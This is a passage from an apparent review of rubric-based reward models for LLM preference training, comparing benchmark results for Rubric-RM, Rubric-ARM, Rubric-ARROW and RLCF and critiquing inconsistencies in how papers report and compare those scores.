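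| Benchmark | DPO, SFT only | DPO, Rubric-ARROW | Iterative DPO, SFT only | Iterative DPO, Rubric-ARROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval average | 47.4 | 50.7 | 49.4 | 53.0 |
| WildBench | 51.8 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| IFEval | 78.0 | 80.7 | 79.4 | 80.3 |
| InfoBench | 82.3 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 83.7 |

The reinforcement-learning stage improved the policy in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. These comparisons are better evidence than the one between Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM, because both versions of Rubric-ARROW share an SFT stage and score answers the same way. They still do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of joint training.

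Some of the other results are flat or negative. After one round of DPO, Rubric-ARROW scored 53.6 on WildBench, the same as Rubric-RM. Further rounds lowered its IFEval score from 80.7 to 80.3 and its IFBench score from 37.4 to 36.7. RIFL did slightly better on InfoBench with iterative DPO, at 84.1. In creative writing, Rubric-ARROW scored 39.8 after one round and 40.5 after several, about a point above Rubric-ARM.

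Rubric-ARROW was 1.7 points less accurate than Rubric-ARM at predicting preferences, but the policies trained with them scored similarly. After one round of DPO, Rubric-ARM's policy led by 1.0 point on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval average and by 0.1 on WildBench and InfoBench, while Rubric-ARROW's policy led by 0.3 on IFEval.

### Scores copied from one paper to another

Many of the baselines in these papers come from earlier publications. Rezaei and colleagues found that training with OnlineRubrics raised the starting model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 28.2 to 30.4. Xu and colleagues list the 30.4 alongside a score of 36.2 for the same starting model, so a reader could easily conclude that online rubrics had made the policy worse. The two papers' scores for the starting model differ by 8 points, far more than the difference between Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM.

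The Arena-Hard score of 56.5 in the same row isn't comparable either, because the opponent is different. Rezaei and colleagues compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model, which scores 50 by definition. In Xu and colleagues' results, an early version of GPT-4 scores exactly 50, which indicates that GPT-4 was the opponent. A 56.5% win rate against a 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of how a policy would do against GPT-4.

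Subtracting each paper's starting score helps compare the methods but doesn't settle which is better. OnlineRubrics gained more than online training with Rubric-ARM on uncorrected AlpacaEval (25.0 points versus 22.7), but less after length correction (2.2 versus 8.6). The runs also used different training data, and Rezaei and colleagues trained on only 1,500 everyday prompts.

The same model can score differently on the same benchmark when another team repeats the test. The published InfoBench score for the checklist method, RLCF, is 84.1, higher than Rubric-ARM's 83.7 after one round of DPO. When Xu and colleagues tested the released RLCF model, it scored 81.5. The starting model also scored lower in their test, at 76.0 instead of 78.1.

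The style-controlled Arena-Hard scores, which are adjusted for length and formatting, contain a less obvious inconsistency. The RLCF paper supplied the scores for the starting model and six trained policies, and all seven are 3.4 to 8.5 points lower with the adjustment than without it. Xu and colleagues' results also include five policies trained with Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM or iterative RLCF, and Jiang and colleagues added six more. All eleven score slightly higher with the adjustment. For RLCF, the adjustment lowers the score by 6.2 points after one round of DPO but raises it by 3.5 after iterative DPO. The policies may differ in style, but such a consistent split suggests that the teams calculated the adjustment differently.

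If so, the 7.6-point gain from Rubric-RM is too high, because it includes a rise from 42.8 to 53.1 on this measure. Without the style-controlled scores, the remaining three measures average 40.3 for the starting model, 47.1 for Rubric-RM and 49.1 for Rubric-ARM. The gain from Rubric-RM falls to 6.7 points and the further gain from Rubric-ARM to 2.1. DPO with Skywork, an ordinary scalar reward model, also averages 47.1, so the separately trained rubric pair did no better on these win rates. It did better at following explicit instructions, since training with Rubric-RM raised the IFEval score while training with Skywork lowered it.

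Averages can mislead even when the individual scores are comparable. After online training, Rubric-ARROW's published average is 65.4 and Rubric-ARM's is 55.4. Xu and colleagues included IFBench, on which all the policies score low, in Rubric-ARM's average, while Jiang and colleagues left it out of Rubric-ARROW's. Without IFBench, Rubric-ARM's average is 65.7, about the same as Rubric-ARROW's.

### What these tests mean by alignment

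Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench use language models as judges. Xu and colleagues describe their results on these benchmarks as "human preference alignment", but the scores measure agreement with a model's preferences, which may differ from people's. The judge used for evaluation may also share biases with the judge used for training, such as the known bias toward longer responses. Training with Rubric-RM raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 13.5 points before length correction and by 5.1 after it.

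IFEval avoids this problem because programs check the answers, for instance by counting words. But a program could also have supplied the reward for such instructions during training, so IFEval, the most objective measure, covers the kind of task for which developers need rubrics least.

Liu and colleagues ran one test in a professional field, using a version of Rubric-RM trained on science and medical data. DPO with this version raised the HealthBench score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 for RM-R1 and 22.5 for ArmoRM. The same version judged 68.3% of pairs of health answers correctly, 16.5 points more than prompted Qwen3-8B. The policy improved only slightly despite this large improvement in judging, although Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy with the prompted judge for comparison.

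The main results of the four papers on frozen reward models include neither human comparisons of the policies' answers nor a separate measure of how often a policy makes false or harmful statements. A single win rate could hide a change like the one in the medical policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on fixed rubrics, which became more complete but less accurate. Safety is a particular concern for Rubric-ARM, which did much worse than Rubric-RM on RM-Bench's safety pairs. A policy trained with Rubric-ARM could learn the wrong behavior from those mistakes without losing points on any of the benchmarks above.

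The policy scores also lack any estimate of how much they would vary between training runs. Kawabata and Sugawara trained their reward models with three random seeds and reported the spread in accuracy, but they gave a single figure for each policy score, as did the other three papers. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 points. Comparing two policies on the same prompts reduces this error but not the variation between training runs. Rubric-ARM's lead over Rubric-RM across many benchmarks is more convincing than its lead on any one benchmark, but one lucky training run could raise a policy's scores on all of them.

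Every policy in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In C2's experiments, the stronger starting model gained less. This is a reason to expect smaller gains for more capable models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Three of the four systems also come from overlapping teams that share training data and baselines. The closest thing to an outside test of Rubric-ARM is the experiment in the previous section, where Li and colleagues used its frozen writer and judge as a baseline for EvoLM. Despite Rubric-ARM's advantage in predicting preferences, the resulting policy did no better on average than one trained on rubrics from prompted Qwen3-8B, and it scored 10 points lower on AlpacaEval. However, Li and colleagues were testing a competing method and may not have used the settings that suit Rubric-ARM best.
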